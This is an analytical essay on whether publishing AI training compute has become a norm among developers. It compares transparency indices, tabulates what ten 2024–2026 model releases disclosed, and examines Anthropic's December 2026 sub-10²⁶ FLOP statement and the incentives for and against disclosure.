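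IBM and Writer account for almost all of the difference in compute scores. The other five companies that wrote reports averaged 1.2 compute points out of nine, and the six that didn't averaged 1.0. Google, Amazon and OpenAI could have added compute figures but chose not to, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Low participation therefore explains little of the lack of compute disclosure, though it may explain much of the low total scores.

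A high score also partly reflects skill at answering the questions. The 2025 questionnaire included a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's AI institutes have partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these had no influence on the scores. Readers can check the scoring because the team publishes every answer with its mark and the reason for it.

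### Indices that measure openness

Two other schemes are based on what a developer has released rather than what it has said. The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, grades individual models as open, partly open or closed on items such as weights, training data, code, documentation and licences. On a scale like that, Meta's GPU-hours could have earned partial credit instead of none, but the index has no separate item for the amount of training compute.

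The Model Openness Framework, which a group working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, sorts models into three classes according to which components are available under open licences. All three classes require the architecture and the final parameters, and the highest also requires the training data and code, but the components don't include a compute figure.

The same model can therefore be rated very differently under the three schemes. Writer's Palmyra X5 gets full marks for compute in the FMTI but doesn't qualify for even the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework, because Writer doesn't release its weights. A fully open model could reach the highest class even if its developer never stated the training FLOP, although anyone with the code, the settings and the number of tokens could calculate it.

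## Testing whether compute disclosure has become a norm

People who call compute disclosure a norm may mean that most developers publish their training compute, that others expect them to, or that developers face consequences if they don't. Either of the first two can be true without the other. In 2026 the leading closed developers don't publish the figure and face almost no consequences for withholding it, although more people now ask for it. Open-weight developers disclose more, mainly by publishing numbers from which readers can calculate the total.

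### What ten releases disclose

The table covers ten models from nine developers. The entries come from the developers' own documents, except the chips used for GPT-6 Astra, which are known from public remarks and press reports. For GLM-5 and Kimi K3, the document is the model card. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Model and release | Access | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip | GPU-hours | Pretraining FLOP by 6ND |
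|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Open-weight | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | H800 | 2.79 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Open-weight | 22 billion | 36 trillion | – | – | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | Open-weight | 17 billion | About 40 trillion | H100 | 5.0 million | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Closed | – | – | TPUv5p | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open-weight | 5.1 billion | "Trillions" | H100 | 2.1 million | – |
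| Olmo 3 32B, November 2025 | Fully open | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | H100 | About 1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Open-weight | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | – | – | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open-weight | 104 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, August 2026 | Closed | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Closed | – | – | Grace Blackwell | – | – |

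None of the eight companies in the table states its model's total training compute in FLOP (the ninth developer, Ai2, is a non-profit). Readers can calculate the total for five of the seven models with downloadable weights, but not for any of the three closed models. The claim that most developers disclose their compute is therefore roughly true of open-weight developers, if publishing the inputs to this calculation counts as disclosure, and false of closed ones.

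Disclosure can also vary within a single company, as OpenAI's two entries in the table show. Its model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, gives the type of chip and the GPU-hours. Thirteen months later, it published neither GPU-hours nor a parameter count for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI evidently doesn't object in principle to publishing such figures, but it withholds them for the models it sells.

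Even the gpt-oss figure doesn't show how much compute went into pretraining. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, 2.1 million GPU-hours come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 5.1 billion active parameters, that would be enough to train on 98 trillion tokens, far more than any token count in the table. Either utilisation was much lower or much of the time went to something other than pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Readers can't tell which, because the card gives the token count only as "trillions".

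GPU-hours are published for four of the ten models, all from 2024 or 2025, but for none of the four models from 2026. Ten models are too few to establish a decline, especially since they come from different companies, but the newest releases don't suggest that the practice is spreading. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also found limited disclosure in 2025, when two of 13 companies published their total training compute in FLOP.

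### The leading models

The most relevant models are those that were the most capable when they were released. Ritchie presents Our World in Data's timeline of these models, which colours each one by whether its developer reported the training compute, outsiders estimated it, or no figure exists. None of the models has a figure reported by its developer, and almost none of the leading models from the past year has even a rough estimate.

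That finding depends a little on what counts as reported. Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's records, where a compute total calculated from Meta's own parameter and token counts for Llama 4 Scout would presumably be classed as an estimate. A looser definition would move some open-weight models into the reported group, but not Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, because their developers don't publish these counts either.

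The gaps also make it harder to compare companies. According to Our World in Data, the seven notable models with the highest compute figures all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic could be absent because it trains with less compute or, equally, because nobody has an estimate for its largest models.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

The main evidence in the other direction is Anthropic's statement of 4 December 2026. The company said that "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many used considerably less.

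Reports differ on where the statement appeared. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to Kaplan's article on measuring capabilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, attributes it to a post by McCandlish and credits Kaplan with explaining the reasons. Both accounts agree on the substance, but the wording leaves much unspecified.

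| Element of the statement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Most" | More than half of the Claude models released in 2026 | Which ones, and how far the others exceed 10²⁶ |
| "Released this year" | Models that customers can use | Three internal models from August, September and November |
| Training compute | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Experiments, and possibly synthetic data and earlier models |
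| Below 10²⁶ FLOP | An upper limit | Whether a model took 2 × 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁵ |

The entry on reinforcement learning comes from backslashN, who reports that McCandlish clarified the point afterwards. It matters because readers would learn little from a limit on pretraining alone if a model got much of its capability from later stages.

The most awkward omission is the compute used to train earlier models. In the same forum discussion, Nesov suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue training from existing models rather than always starting over. If Anthropic trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then used another 6 × 10²⁵ to turn it into the next version, each run would be below 10²⁶, but the newer model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ under the EU's cumulative rule. 机器之心 describes the limit as applying to a single training run, so the statement may be compatible with such a case.

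### What a limit tells readers that a number would not

Anthropic's limit applies to a whole group of models, so it is more useful for some policy questions than an exact figure for one Claude model, though the exact figure would be more informative about that model.

The clearest example is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, SB 53 doesn't require a report on most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Readers could have dismissed a single figure below the threshold, say 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as an exception. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

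An upper limit on training compute can also partly show how much progress comes from better methods. In the earlier example, a company's first model took 10²⁵ FLOP, and its next one would have needed 100 times as much with the old methods. If the company says only that the second model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grew less than tenfold, so better methods contributed more than tenfold. Methods therefore account for over half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, though calculating their exact share would require an exact compute figure.

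It also shows roughly what it takes to train such a model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, or about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour. backslashN considers this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller clusters could train models near the frontier. Nesov is less worried, since the most dangerous capabilities may require more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and they can't be checked against Anthropic's limit because Fable may be one of the exceptions.

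The limit doesn't help measure growth from one Claude model to the next. It also can't fill a gap in Our World in Data's timeline, because Anthropic didn't name the models.

### Why Anthropic disclosed it

Anthropic had a reason to publish this fact. McCandlish said that since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. Evidence that a 10²⁶ threshold misses capable models supports that recommendation. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but the disclosure also advertised Anthropic's efficiency.

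The dispute over the threshold shows how much a missing figure can matter. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he called it about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. The 10²⁷ figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but over ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic's statement came four days after his objection, so nobody outside the company could have corrected him with any confidence at the time.

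McCandlish's explanation is evidence that disclosure was not already a norm. He acknowledged that the major labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that disclosing Anthropic's would have a downside, but he thought the subject had become too important for continued secrecy. A company following a common practice wouldn't need to justify it this way.

### What others expect

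Researchers increasingly expect disclosure. Bachler and his co-authors want publication to be compulsory, and Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide all their compute. Anthropic has itself proposed letting the public track compute allocation. These are still mostly demands for a new practice, so nobody could reasonably accuse a company that ignores them of breaking with custom.

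In another recent disclosure, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to its newest models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for sharing this despite real downsides for the company. He also quotes a METR employee offering "huge kudos" and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanking OpenAI with the words "More than Anthropic did!" Such warm thanks suggest that these commentators had not expected the disclosure.

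Anthropic answered twelve days later with its own curve, going back to the first Claude. Kaplan noted that "labs rarely share this kind of data" and said he was responding in kind. 机器之心 reports that at least one commenter then called on Google to do the same. Disclosure can become expected when competitors match each other like this, because a company that stays silent becomes more noticeable.

Companies are starting to report loss, but it can't stand in for training compute. Losses can't be compared directly between companies, since each measures loss on different text. Kaplan argues that loss also misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137.

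Some experts may come to expect compute figures less. The METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks loss is a better measure than compute for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan believes that a developer could stay at the frontier with training runs of no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, without slowing its research at all. If that's right, training compute will be a worse guide to capability, but it will still be needed to calculate how efficient the methods have become.

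Legislators mostly expect developers to report to authorities in confidence rather than publicly. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), based on more than 150 documents, found that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on confidential disclosure. The report covers the effects of models after release, such as how people use them and what incidents occur, so it isn't direct evidence about compute, but companies that can satisfy regulators privately have less reason to publish.

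### Whether silence has a cost

The EU can fine a developer for failing to document its training compute, but no law punishes a developer for keeping the figure from the public. Voluntary disclosure would therefore depend on other pressures, such as the risk of losing customers, damage to the developer's reputation, or demands from employees and investors.

There is little sign of any of these. Anthropic came fourth in the 2025 transparency index with no points for compute, and AI21 came third despite withdrawing its figure. Few people outside the field read the individual indicators, and a company that declines to take part may have no score.

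Customers don't seem to mind the lack of disclosure either. In Luccioni and colleagues' OpenRouter data, customers mostly used models without published compute, environmental data or weights. Buyers choose a model mainly by its quality and price, and knowing its training compute would add little to what they can learn about these by trying it.

The developers who do publish are the ones who say it puts them at a disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's loss figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and McCandlish conceded the same about compute. If disclosure were an established norm, staying silent would hurt a developer more than publishing, which is not currently the case.

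Reputation may still put some pressure on developers to disclose. Kokotajlo's unfavourable comparison with Anthropic came before Kaplan's article. However, Kaplan doesn't mention it and presents the article as a contribution to the debate on pacing. A public comparison between two rivals probably has more effect than an index score, especially when both have promised to be transparent.

### Why a developer might disclose compute before data

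A secretive developer that began to disclose details of its models would probably start with training compute. A total in FLOP is one number, which the developer can round. It carries little copyright risk, because it doesn't identify any book or website. Ritchie points out that large developers already have to know the number for regulatory reporting and could publish it by the end of the day.

Outsiders will estimate a model's training compute even if its developer doesn't disclose it, so secrecy often leaves a wrong number in circulation. Anthropic's statement corrected estimates that were too high. A company whose compute has been underestimated has less to gain from a correction, particularly if the true figure would draw attention to its electricity use or put it above a legal threshold. Voluntary disclosures may therefore come disproportionately from developers that used little compute.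 DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million and Anthropic's upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP both fit that pattern, but two cases are too few to establish it.

Most developers haven't followed the expected order. Only gpt-oss clearly fits, with exact GPU-hours but only a vague description of the amount of data. Alibaba and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, did the opposite, publishing the number of tokens but not the chips or GPU-hours used. Chinese developers may have an extra reason to avoid discussing hardware, because American export controls restrict which chips they can buy. In the 2025 transparency index, too, more companies disclosed the amount of data than the compute.

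Closed developers also disclose more about their data than their compute, though only in general terms, as Anthropic does in its system card for Fable 5.1. EU law encourages this, because the only thing it requires them to publish is a summary of their training content.

The reasons for starting with compute are sound, but they mainly show that disclosure would be easy. Copyright holders had lawsuits and legislation to support their demands for information about data, while the researchers who want compute figures have no comparable leverage.

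### Why the largest developers still hold back

If a frontier developer published its total training compute, rivals could see how efficient its methods are. That information becomes more valuable as better methods account for more of the progress. Kaplan's argument that compute no longer tracks capability may therefore make developers more reluctant to publish their totals, even though it makes the figure seem less important.

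Each company also benefits when its competitors disclose their compute and loses when it discloses its own. OpenAI and Google would each like to know the other's compute, and either could learn it without revealing its own by waiting for the other to publish. So a company may be willing to publish but not want to be first.

Giving outside experts confidential access relieves some of the remaining pressure to disclose publicly. Since METR's assessment, Anthropic can truthfully say that independent experts have examined confidential evidence about its research, although it redacted much of that evidence from the published version.

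Companies may be able to avoid the problem of going first by exchanging data, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with loss curves. OpenAI had to wait less than two weeks for Anthropic's data. Compute totals would be harder to exchange because the companies would first have to agree on what to count. Agreeing on a release date would also help, because no company would have to publish before its rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could start with models they no longer sell.
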